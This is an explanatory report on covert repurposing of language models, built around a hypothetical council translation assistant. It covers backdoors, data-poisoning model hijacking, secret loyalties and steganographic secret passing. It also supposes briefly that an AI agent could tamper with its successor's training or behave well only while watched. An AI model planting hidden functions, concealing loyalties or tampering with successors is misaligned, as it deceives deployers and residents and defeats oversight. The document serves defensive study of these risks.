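# Security risks of dual-purpose and covertly repurposed language models

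## How a language model reaches its users, and who can change it on the way

A large language model is a computer system that produces text a fragment of a word at a time. Organisations use such models to translate, summarise, answer questions and write software. Most use a model that another company trained. A third party has often adapted it, and it may run on yet another company's machines. A dual-purpose model does the job its supplier released it for and also a second, undisclosed job. A model is covertly repurposed when someone gives it such a job without telling the people responsible for the model. A model's declared function is what its supplier says it is for and should do. Its hidden function is the job concealed from the people responsible for it.

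Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI on hidden behaviour in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that the programme tried its detectors on models from public repositories and had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the report also calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

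### The parts of a deployed model

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. In symbols, the model computes

p(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Small models have a few hundred million weights, the largest open ones a trillion or more. The formula also shows where a reply can change. Someone can alter θ, or the tokens that come ahead of the user's own, or the software that does the computing and picking.

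During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts each weight to make the token that came next in the text more probable. A base model is any model from which a later version was made, and a fine-tune is a version made by training a base model further on new examples. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) mapped some 109,000 models and found that 42.8% of the base models were themselves fine-tunes, with one chain 40 generations long.

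An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small file of added weights that changes a base model without replacing it. If the base model has a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (almost 16.8 million), the adapter can hold two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the software computes with W + BA. The two tables contain 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as W.

A quantized model is a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, but makes the weights less precise.

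Two more parts, the system prompt and the serving software, are separate from the weights. The system prompt consists of written instructions, such as "translate the following letter into English", that the software places before the user's text. The serving software loads the weights, assembles the tokens, runs the computation and sends back the reply.

### The parties, and a council's translation assistant

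In a hypothetical example, a city council runs a translation assistant on its website. Residents write in their own languages about housing, benefits or school places. The assistant translates their messages into English for the staff, then translates the staff's replies into the residents' languages. Its declared function is to translate faithfully, without adding or omitting anything.

The original developer is a company that trained the base model and published its weights, so the base model is open-weight. The fine-tuner is a contractor the council hired, which trained an adapter on old council letters and their translations. The contractor got the base model from a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. A cloud company hosts the finished assistant. The council is the deployer, which puts the model to use and is accountable for it to the users, who are residents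 and council staff. An outside auditor, if the council hires one, examines the system for a fee and has no part in running it.

This division of labour is normal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, more so in generative AI than in older predictive systems. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sorts those involved into developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities, and lets one organisation hold several roles. The contractor is a developer because it adapts a model, and both it and the council are system operators, the contractor because it deploys a model under contract. The standard has no separate role for hubs, and it covers auditors only as the independent security testers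 whom developers and operators "should" use.

Hugging Face is the main hub for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million of its models as family trees running from base models to their fine-tunes. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) draws on about three million recorded links between parent and child models there, including fine-tuning, merging (blending the weights of several models), adapters and quantization. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, just 161 base models account for 98,436 descendants, about 90% of the total. A flaw in one popular base model could therefore reach many organisations, if it survives later training. Checking these base models well would cover the common starting points, but not the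 changes people make afterwards.

A model often passes through intermediaries between its developer and whoever fine-tunes it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of these intermediaries, who compress, convert and repackage other people's models. Three such groups that the council has probably never heard of, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

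### From training data to reply

**Training data.** The developer of the base model collected much of its text from the web, so anyone who controls a page or server in that collection has some influence over what the model learned. Other models also had influence, because developers now use them to write, filter and grade training material. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents a tool that traces these dependencies through public documents. For four unusually well-documented releases, it recovered 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps, and in several cases the original developers had not known of them. The tool finds only documented dependencies, so the true number is higher.

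The contractor can seldom inspect any of this. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The council's own letters are a separate and much smaller set of data, small enough for a person to read. Council staff, the translators who prepared the letters and the contractor's employees all have access to them.

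**Weights.** While the base model is in training, the developer's staff can change its weights. After publication, anyone can download the file, train it further and upload the result under another name, and the hub's operator controls the storage. The contractor has to decide whether the file it downloaded is the one it wanted. Signatures and provenance records can help with this, but people don't seem to use them much. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build on them. To verify a base model, 60.0% of the publishers and 40.0% of the builders used the labels and descriptions on the hub, while 24.0% of the publishers and 14.7% of the builders did a manual audit or looked at the weights. These figures are rough because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited builders replied,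 and people who answer surveys about model documentation may well be more careful than most.

**Compressed copy.** The contractor might use a compressed version to save on hosting. Whoever made it converted every weight in the model and may never have tested the result. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally, and found no record of functional testing by any of the registries examined. Seven files solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision copies of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so plain rounding had made these models useless and nobody had damaged the files. For one of the models, using a sample text to guide the rounding raised the score at three compression levels from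 zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

Nobody in that case meant any harm, and the failures were confined to small, heavily compressed models. Even so, a party that does no training can determine whether a model works at all, and a file can match its stated recipe exactly and still not do its job. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. For the council, that means testing the compressed copy with the adapter attached, because the developer's published scores are for a different version of the model.

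The contractor's engineers train the adapter, a file separate from the base model, and send it to the cloud company, whose administrators can replace it. Replacing the adapter doesn't change the base model's file, so a check of only that file would still pass.

**System prompt.** The contractor wrote the assistant's instructions and the council approved them. Anyone with administrator rights over the configuration, at the contractor or perhaps at the cloud company, can rewrite them in a minute without training the model or leaving a trace in its weights. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. Showing the log to the operator is optional, so the council would be wise to require both in its contract.

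**Serving software.** The cloud company runs the program that joins the prompt to the resident's letter, computes the reply and returns it. Someone who controls that program can store the letters, edit the translations or send certain requests to a different model, all without changing the original model's weights. Outsiders sometimes gain this kind of access. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz bypassed the isolation between customers at SAP's AI service and at Hugging Face and reached private models. The researchers reported their findings to the owners. Running the assistant in-house would avoid sharing machines with other customers, but insiders would still have valid passwords and know the system.

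The translation then reaches the resident, who may well not read the other language. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models that go into a modern system. The council, for example, is responsible for every step in the chain but controls only two or three.

### Why ordinary software review does not carry over

Organisations have long bought software from strangers, and they have ways of checking it. A reviewer can read the source code, compare one version with the next and ask about every line that changed. If a programmer had written an instruction to soften complaints about one landlord, a patient reviewer could find it in the source code, even if it were well disguised.

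Ordinary review still works for part of the chain. The serving software is code and the system prompt is plain text, so the council could demand a review of both and a record of every change. The weights are harder to review this way. Ajibode and colleagues note that models carry learned behaviour shaped by data and optimisation, whereas conventional software has explicit human logic. No single number in the file means "landlord" or "soften". Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, which also affect many other behaviours. Comparing two versions gives a list of small numerical differences, possibly billions of them, and a legitimate fine-tune produces such a list too.

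The remaining option is testing, but testers cannot try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible inputs of only twenty tokens, and a resident's letter runs to hundreds. Testing a sample is a good way to catch frequent faults but a poor way to catch a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger is often a phrase in the input. Under NIST's definition of such tampering, the trigger must be rare in normal use for the attack to work, because users would otherwise become suspicious.

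What a tester can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, a person can only send the model text and read its replies. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity while it runs. NIST defines these terms by what an attacker knows. In its definition, white-box means full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box. In the example, the contractor has white-box access to the model it adapted, though probably not to the base model's training data. The council has the same black-box access as a resident, unless its contract provides for more. White-box access allows measurements and comparisons that querying cannot replace, although the weights themselves are still not human-readable.

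Every such test also makes mistakes. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Suppose the rate is 2%. The council has only one model to check, so it might readily accept a one-in-fifty chance of rejecting a clean assistant. A hub with two million clean models would get 40,000 false alarms from the same test. If the hub also held twenty tampered models and the test caught them all, about one alarm in two thousand would be real.

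## What counts as covert repurposing

If the council's contractor trains the adapter to soften complaints about one landlord when translating them into English, but to translate every other letter accurately, that is a clear case of covert repurposing. Many cases are less clear, including some in which nobody changes the weights, so the term needs an exact definition.

### Three conditions

Someone has covertly repurposed a model if:

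1. the model has a second function or use besides its declared function;
2. whoever knows about the second function keeps it from someone who is answerable for the model or affected by it; and
3. the declared function keeps working, so nothing prompts an inquiry.

"Model" here means the model as people use it, including its adapter, system prompt and serving software. If it meant only the weights, the definition would exclude changes to the system prompt or serving software, however much they changed the replies.

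A system gains a second function when someone makes a lasting change to it so that it does something more, as the contractor did with the adapter. It gains a second use when someone diverts what passes through it in ordinary service, such as residents' letters, to another purpose. Neither has to be harmful. Other definitions are stricter. NIST defines a Trojan in a model as a malicious modification, and *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018), a study of hidden access in conventional software, requires that a backdoor compromise the system's expected security. Those definitions suit people looking for attackers, but they may exclude a contractor that has the assistant collect residents' spelling mistakes to improve its next product. The council might not object to that, but it can't decide whether to object unless it knows about the collection.

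Secrecy counts if the repurposing is hidden from either the people who are answerable or the people who are affected. If only answerable people counted, an organisation could never covertly repurpose its own model, whatever it did to its users. Answerable people are included because the council might have to answer to a regulator for a hidden function even if it made no difference to any resident. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) is about as broad. It defines a secret loyalty as a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without disclosing it, and it lists "operators, auditors, users, or other affected parties" as the people who might not know. A secret loyalty is one kind of hidden function. Another is an unrelated task that someone makes the model perform, as in the model hijacking experiments.

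Secrecy matters because people can respond only to a loyalty they know about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper on the same research programme, argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly. If an assistant openly favours a landlord, the council can refuse to buy it and a local newspaper can write about it.

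A model can meet the condition about the declared function despite some failures, as long as the people who would notice a fault don't see one. For example, a translation assistant that softens complaints about a landlord is no longer translating those letters faithfully. If 3 of the 1,000 letters that arrive in a month mention the landlord, and a bilingual officer checks 50 letters at random, she has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three. She would still have to notice that "the ceiling is coming down" had become "the ceiling needs some attention".

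### What falls outside

"Dual-purpose" is easy to confuse with "dual-use", an older policy term for one ability with good and bad uses. Translation is dual-use because the same skill can turn a resident's letter into English and a fraudster's letter into Polish. The supplier of a dual-use ability knows what the model does and has to decide who may use it and for what, whereas somebody first has to find out that a dual-purpose model has a second function. The two problems therefore call for different remedies, although a model can be both dual-use and dual-purpose.

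Several kinds of attack resemble covert repurposing but don't give the model a lasting second function. Jailbreaking is one of them. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user writes prompts that get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. The model itself doesn't change, so the next user gets the same one as before. By contrast, training a model to lift its restrictions for anyone who types a particular word does give it a lasting second function.

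Prompt injection exploits software that joins untrusted text to trusted instructions in a single input. For example, a letter might contain a sentence telling the model to mark the sender's case as urgent. Willison (2024) objects to people using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which the user works against the model's restrictions. An injected instruction can instead come from a third party and work against the user. A single injected letter affects only one translation, so it isn't covert repurposing. If the same sentence were in a glossary that the assistant consults for every letter, its effect would last and the case would be hard to distinguish from a secretly edited system prompt, so the definition should treat the two alike.

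A thief who uses the contractor's password to run the model at the contractor's expense is stealing a service. This resembles covert repurposing because the use is secret and the assistant keeps working. But the thief is only applying the model's ordinary abilities to their own texts, and nobody has changed the assistant or diverted the residents' letters. It would be covert repurposing if the thief used the same password to rewrite the system prompt.

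Some attackers only want to make a model worse. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. NIST similarly distinguishes attacks on a system's availability from attacks that make it produce what the attacker wants. Sabotage fails the condition that the declared function keeps working, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. In an earlier blog post, however, Banerjee concedes that some attacks could harm a model's real-world work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. For example, users might never complain about a translator that is slightly worse in only one language. This would still be sabotage, because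 the translator has no second function.

A model can also pick up a flaw by accident. If the council's old translators habitually toned down angry letters, the adapter would learn to do the same. As long as nobody knows about the flaw, nobody is concealing it, so it counts as an ordinary error, like inaccuracy. NIST also leaves such errors out of its catalogue of attacks.

Finally, a model might develop a goal of its own in training and behave well only while people are watching. This isn't covert repurposing, because no one gave the model its second aim. But Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, since companies use models to help build the next ones and an agent could tamper with its successor's training. The successor's hidden function would then come from outside it, though not from a person. It seems best to let "someone" include an AI system and count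 this as covert repurposing, because defenders would face the same altered data and misleading records whether a person or an AI did the tampering.

### Five variants of the council's assistant

| What happens | Who does not know | Do the weights change? | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor plants a function in the adapter | Council, cloud company, residents | Yes, in the adapter; the base model's file stays the same | Yes |
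| The cloud company quietly runs a different model | Council, contractor, residents | The approved file stays the same, but other weights do the work | Only if the new model has a second function |
| The council uses the unmodified model to profile residents | Residents | No | Yes, with some strain |
| An employee secretly edits the system prompt | Employer, council, residents | No | Yes, if the model includes its instructions |
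| The supplier discloses the second function only in fine print | Residents, and probably the council | Perhaps | It depends on who read the fine print |

If the cloud company swaps in a cheaper model to save money, and that model only translates, the council has a contract dispute because it is getting less than it paid for. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a different swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. The contractor's precautions over its training data don't protect against this, because the model trained on that data is no longer running.

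The profiling case is the hardest to classify. Suppose staff run residents' letters through the model again, this time with an instruction to list everyone who mentions rent arrears or a partner living abroad, and pass the list to the benefit fraud team. The weights are the ones the council approved. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) defines a backdoor in conventional software as a mechanism that subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, runs without the owner's consent and is under the control of an undisclosed actor. The profiling does not meet this definition, because the owner is the council, which knows about it and consents.

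The case belongs inside the definition because the residents believe they are using a translator and have less power than anyone else in the chain to check. It is also what people already call misuse of personal data. Examining the model would never reveal it, since the model has nothing wrong with it, so the place to look for evidence is the council's own records.

Zdziarski's requirement of an undisclosed controller is also why "backdoor" can't be used as a synonym for "hidden function". The contractor's adapter has a hidden function but needs no controller, because it softens complaints about the landlord whether or not the contractor is still in business.

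The edited system prompt counts as covert repurposing whether the editor is an employee or an intruder with an employee's password, and the difference doesn't matter to the residents. Zdziarski would distinguish the two cases, because he calls a hacked mechanism "compromised" and reserves "backdoor" for what its maker intended. The employee's case shows most clearly why the definition has to cover more than the weights, which the edit doesn't change.

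Fine print makes the secrecy condition harder to apply. Suppose page 31 of the supplier's terms permits it to "derive housing market insights from service content". On paper, the supplier has hidden nothing. Zdziarski holds that disclosure can imply consent as long as the owner goes on making an informed decision, and that software which changes its purpose without notice breaks the agreement. The council can therefore treat a function as covert if nobody with the power to refuse it knew about it in time to do so. If the council's lawyers read page 31 and signed anyway, the supplier hasn't deceived the council. But the residents still don't know, and the council is now in much the same position as if it had profiled them itself.

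### Whether someone has to mean it

The secrecy condition already requires some intent, since somebody has to know about the second function and keep quiet about it. Writers on hidden behaviour disagree about whether somebody must also have put the behaviour there on purpose.

Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as an intentional construct that the implementer knows about and the end user doesn't. Zdziarski also requires intent, because otherwise every programming error that lets an intruder in would count as a backdoor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise covers only models that someone has "intentionally caused" to serve a particular party.

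Whether someone planted a hidden goal also matters in practice. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay on how a model could acquire a hidden goal, separates the goal's origin from its content and lists what changes when the goal comes from an attacker rather than an accident in training. An attacker has to get in through something the defenders control, such as the training data or an employee's access rights, and may leave traces there. An attacker can also study the audits and prepare for them, and can be deterred by the threat of prison.

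A test measures what a model does, and the same behaviour can be planted or arise by accident. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that, without some assumption about how the training data is structured, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data makes a working detector possible. The detector is only as reliable as that assumption, and even a correct detection doesn't reveal anyone's motive.

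In two reported cases, someone who found a hidden way past a model's guardrails by testing could not have told whether it was put there deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator deliberately gave DeepSeek R1 such a bypass by placing text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee's blog post, Pliny also gave xAI's Grok 4 a bypass, but unintentionally, because xAI had trained it on posts full of his jailbreaks.

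*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. This definition leaves out the word "intentionally", which suits auditors better because they could in principle establish the things it describes. The essay on schemer motivations also argues that keeping poisoned data out is not enough, because developers need to look for accidental loyalties as well as planted ones.

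Evidence of intent has to come from outside the test. Thomas and Francillon compare what the developer designed, what the system does and what the user expects. A backdoor is part of the developer's design but not of what the user expects, while an accidental flaw is part of neither. To establish what the developer intended, they suggest reading the source code's change history or, if the source is closed, comparing successive releases. This is harder with a language model because its developer never wrote the behaviour down as code. The nearest equivalents are the training data, the instructions to the people who prepared it and the log of who changed what.

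A model's behaviour can raise or lower suspicion that it was deliberately repurposed. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that loyalty to someone prominent in the training data is only weak evidence of this, because models often pick up odd quirks, while a loyalty that looks optimised for concealment is stronger evidence. The essay also raises the concern that if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidents.

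Covert repurposing should require intent to conceal a function, but not intent to create it. Suppose the contractor discovers that its adapter has accidentally learned to soften complaints. If it tells the council, the council has a faulty product. If it says nothing because the landlord is also a client, it has covertly repurposed the model, although it never planted anything. Thomas and Francillon note that many manufacturers describe the backdoors in their devices as accidents or leftover debugging tools. Under this rule, that explanation would cover only the time before the manufacturer knew. An auditor who has only the model should report an undisclosed function of unknown origin, and leave the question of who knew to someone with access to the records and the people involved.

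### Theft and alteration

Much of the public discussion of securing AI models concerns theft. Someone who copies a company's weights can run the model without paying and without the company's restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets too little attention. They borrow three terms from information security: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it free from tampering) and availability (keeping the system running). In their view, companies protect availability because outages cost them money, and a RAND report on securing model weights has at least set out a framework for confidentiality. They know of no equivalent framework for integrity.

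Protecting a model's weights from theft is not enough to prevent someone from altering the model. A thief has to copy a very large file out of the developer's systems, but someone who wants to alter the model may not need access to those systems at all. If an outsider plants text on a public web page and it gets through the developer's filters, the developer itself trains the altered model, then guards the altered weights as carefully as it would clean ones. An employee who prepares the private data used later in training has legitimate access to it and doesn't need to copy anything. Someone who can write to the machines that run the model can replace the wethe weights file without reading the original.

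Some defences, such as strict access controls and programmes to catch disloyal staff, make both copying and tampering harder. But a limit on how much data can leave a server does not stop someone from uploading a small adapter file. The only risk to the council's model file is alteration, because the developer has published the base model's weights and nobody needs to steal them.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about people who edit the weights directly. They point out that setting weights to zero leaves obvious zeros, and that adding random noise makes the model's prediction error jump when the developer compares it with saved copies from earlier in training. Both examples are sabotage, however. An edit that leaves the declared function working would, almost by definition, barely change the usual scores. Banerjee also suspects that some developers are moving too fast to make the comparison,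 and the council has no earlier copies to compare.

Their ranking of attackers may not apply to the council either. They write about the most advanced systems and think nation states are the most likely attackers. They largely discount criminals who are after money, because ransomware or stolen weights would pay better for less effort. That reasoning is plausible for an attack on a leading AI company, but less so for a landlord who knows someone at the contractor and would need only a favour and an afternoon's work.

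Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. The contractor was authorised to train the adapter, so the landlord function breaches integrity only because it was added secretly. The definition does not cover the council that profiles its residents, because the council has not modified its model. Protecting that model from theft and tampering would not help the residents.

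## Models that perform a second task

A contractor who hides a function in the council's adapter needs one model to perform a second task without getting worse at the first. Researchers have tested whether this is possible since 2018, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2021

An image classifier scores a picture for each category on a fixed list and outputs the highest-scoring one. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six classifiers that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small pictures into ten categories. They did this without changing the weights, by adding one fixed pattern to every picture and deciding in advance what each output would stand for. For counting, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant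 ten. All six classifiers counted the squares correctly at least 97% of the time and read the digits correctly about 95% to 98% of the time, but they sorted the small pictures correctly only 59% to 69% of the time.

Elsayed and colleagues called this adversarial reprogramming. They needed a copy of the weights to find the pattern, but could then use it just by sending in pictures. This isn't covert repurposing because, as with a jailbreak, the model itself doesn't change. *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a 2025 survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues, puts adversarial reprogramming and ordinary prompting under one principle, because both redirect a fixed model by changing its input. Reprogramming no longer looks like an attack, since most people who use a language model today are doing a version of what Elsayed and colleagues warned about.

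Model hijacking changes someone else's model so that it performs a different task without its owner noticing. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced the term in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker only has to get examples into the training data, and the owner then unknowingly trains the model on the second task. When the hidden task was reading handwritten digits, the hijacked models were over 99% accurate at it. A classifier of celebrity faces lost no accuracy at its declared task, and a classifier of small pictures lost less than 1%. Accuracy was lower on harder hidden tasks, at 58.6% for sorting pictures into ten kinds and 73.7% for classifying faces. Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the hidden task is to give one chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

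### Translation and summarisation, 2023

In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment closest to the council's assistant. They hijacked a model that translated English into German, so that its translations also carried the answer to a second question, such as whether a film review was favourable. The English text needed no special phrase to trigger this, and only someone who knew how the answer was encoded could recover it. They did the same with a model that summarised news articles and another that continued a piece of text.

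The percentages below are the share of test texts for which the attacker recovered the right category. They do not measure translation quality or how often anyone noticed.

| Declared task | Hidden task | Hijacked model | Model trained openly for the hidden task | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Film reviews, favourable or not | 84.63% | 94.38% | 50% |
| Translation | Topic of a news item, out of four | 93.30% | 95.10% | 25% |
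| Translation | Mood of a tweet, out of three | 55.34% | 69.14% | 33% |
| Summarisation | Film reviews, favourable or not | 89.79% | 94.38% | 50% |
| Summarisation | Longer film reviews, favourable or not | 92.44% | 95.49% | 50% |
| Continuing a text | Film reviews, favourable or not | 67.48% | 94.38% | 50% |

Hijacking barely affected performance on the declared task. On a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, the clean model scored 28.47 and the hijacked ones scored between 28.16 and 29.01. A customer who looked only at that score would have accepted all of them. Scores dropped on only some of the texts that the attacker cared about. The score for translated tweets fell from 36.31 to 30.95, but the score for news items rose, probably because the planted examples trained the model on longer texts.

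The attacker needs considerable influence over the training data. Si and colleagues planted 63,450 examples in a training set of about 4.5 million, or about 1.4%. They report the share as less than 0.02%, which seems to be a decimal error. With a tenth as many planted examples, the attacker recovered the right category 52.87% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. An outsider might still be able to plant enough examples in text that a developer collects from the web, but planting them in the council's letters would take someone who helps to prepare those letters.

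Filtering the data didn't work well. Si and colleagues tried an existing tool that looks for words that don't fit their sentence. At the setting that spared the most clean data, it flagged 77.2% of the planted translations and 51.1% of the genuine ones. Removing everything it flagged would therefore discard just over half of the genuine translations and leave nearly a quarter of the planted ones in the training data.

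### A second task without any tampering

The hijacking experiments so far involved interfering with a model's training, but *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) did not. A model often learns more than its declared task requires, and someone who studies its full output or internal activity can use that extra learning for another task. The researchers used a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays to tell viral from bacterial pneumonia, with 76% to 78% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They also used models trained to recognise emotions to identify people. Two of the four designs picked the right person out of 40 more than 60% of the time, although none of the 40 had been in the training data.

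Other results were much weaker. Models trained to estimate age predicted a person's gender with only 55% to 63% accuracy. A model trained on heart recordings distinguished spoken digits with 23% to 26% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Ghorbel and colleagues also got results from untrained networks with random weights. If an untrained network works, the attacker isn't exploiting anything the owner's model has learned. The results on related tasks are therefore more serious, because those models had learned something about people that their declared task didn't require.

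In one of *SnatchML*'s two scenarios, the attacker is the model's owner. A company or public authority buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor, connects it to its security cameras and secretly uses the same pictures to track members of a minority. An inspector would find the vendor's weights and the pictures unaltered. Like the council that profiles its residents, this owner has covertly repurposed a model without changing it. Ghorbel and colleagues add that such misuse undermines rules that grade a system's risk by the task its developer trained it for. The owner of a language model doesn't need their technique, since a different instruction is enough.

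The first of two defences they tested was to look for the smallest version of each model that still did its declared task. For one pneumonia model, this barely reduced accuracy, from 85.3% to 85.1%. An outsider who saw only the output scores became much less able to tell the two kinds of pneumonia apart, with success falling from 76.4% to 54.1%. For someone who could see the model's internal activity, as the owner can, success fell only from 78.7% to 75.6%. With other models and tasks, shrinking the model sometimes made no difference.

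The second defence, meta-unlearning, trains a model to do badly at a named second task while it learns its declared one. It cut one emotion classifier's accuracy at its declared task from 94% to 67%, a loss few customers would accept, and the success rate of the *SnatchML* attack rose slightly, from 29% to 33%. The defence did hinder an attacker who trained a separate network to do the hijacking, reducing the success rate from 84% to 12%. But the developer has to know in advance which second task to suppress, and nobody can list every possible use of a camera. A vendor would also have to build in either defence before the sale, because an owner who plans to misuse a model won't add one.

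### Models from a marketplace

*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has complete control of the training. The attacker is either a contractor hired to train a company's model or someone who uploads a useful model to a hub for others to adopt. The hijacked image classifiers kept about 98% of a clean model's accuracy on the declared task. On the hidden task, they mostly reached more than 85% of the performance of a model trained only for that task, and over 60% in the worst cases. The hidden task could have more categories than the declared one, which Salem and colleagues' method did not allow. *CAMH* leaves detection to future work.

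They describe the marketplace scenario but report no real case of it. For the attack to work, someone must choose the attacker's model out of the millions on offer and deploy it where outsiders can send it inputs, and the attacker must find out where that is. The service must also return the model's scores for every category, because the attacker works out the hidden answer from those. Anyone with a web browser can send inputs to the council's assistant, but it returns a translation and no scores. A tool that only council staff can reach would be useless to this attacker. Deployers can make this attack much harder by returning only the final answer, though that would not have stopped Si and colleagues, whose hidden answers were in the text itself.

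The contractor scenario is more plausible because the contractor already knows who the customer is and where the model will run. The contractor also has a financial reason to do the declared job well.

### How far this applies to current models

All of these models are small, and most of the designs are old. An ordinary open language model today has eight billion weights or more. The translation and summarisation models were versions of BART, which dates from 2019 and has about 140 million weights in its smaller form. GPT-2, which continued texts, is from the same year. The image classifiers that He and colleagues used have a 2015 design, and the smaller has about 12 million weights.

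No one appears to have published a repeat of Si and colleagues' experiment on a current language model, and existing results give mixed evidence about how well it would work. Larger models were usually better at the hidden task. Si and colleagues' success rate on film reviews rose from 84.63% with the smaller BART model to 92.20% with the larger one, and He and colleagues also found that their larger classifier did better on the harder hidden tasks. But the hijacking worked worst on GPT-2, the closest of these models to today's chatbots. Si and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's freedom in continuing a text, whereas a translation has to stay close to the original. Current chatbots have that freedom too, although they follow instructions far more closely than GPT-2 did.

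In the closest recent experiment, *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), models with eight billion weights passed on short secrets from their input in ordinary-looking replies. The altered models scored lower on several benchmarks, and readers who knew to look for them were 79% to 91% accurate. A brief round of clean fine-tuning largely removed the behaviour. If that holds more generally, the contractor's own training gives the council some protection against a tampered base model. It gives none against tampering by the contractor, because nobody trains the assistant afterwards.

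Newer work also uses the word "hijacking" differently. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), for instance, describes a backdoor that spreads when people merge models from public hubs, which involves no second task in the sense used here.

### Whether the owner pays

Salem and colleagues say that hijacking harms a model's owner in two ways, and later papers repeat the claim. The first is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs a task on the owner's model and the owner pays for the machines. The second is accountability, since the owner gets the blame for a service it never meant to offer.

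Parasitic computing makes sense only if the stolen service is worth the effort of stealing it. Salem and colleagues quote hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, or about $960 to $21,400 for a year of continuous use. Someone who wants to sort film reviews could save that money by hijacking a translation model. But they would have to plant tens of thousands of examples in another organisation's training data, wait for it to train and release the model, and accept worse results than they would get from training the same small model openly.

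The argument is weaker still for general-purpose language models, because they will already do most tasks for anyone who asks. Deployers try to prevent this by telling the model to stick to its job, with mixed success. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) set up 20 open-weight models as single-purpose assistants, such as one for scheduling medical appointments, and sent them exam questions on other subjects. On average, the models failed to turn away 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of those reworded to look relevant. Someone who wants free work out of the council's assistant can probably get it by asking, without hijacking the assistant. Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably, raising one Llama model's score by 41%.

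People are taking free computing on a large scale. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding assistants into a general service for other software, in breach of the providers' conditions. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of their repositories were created in 2026. One project cited in the paper uses the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to power programming tools, presumably at the company's expense.

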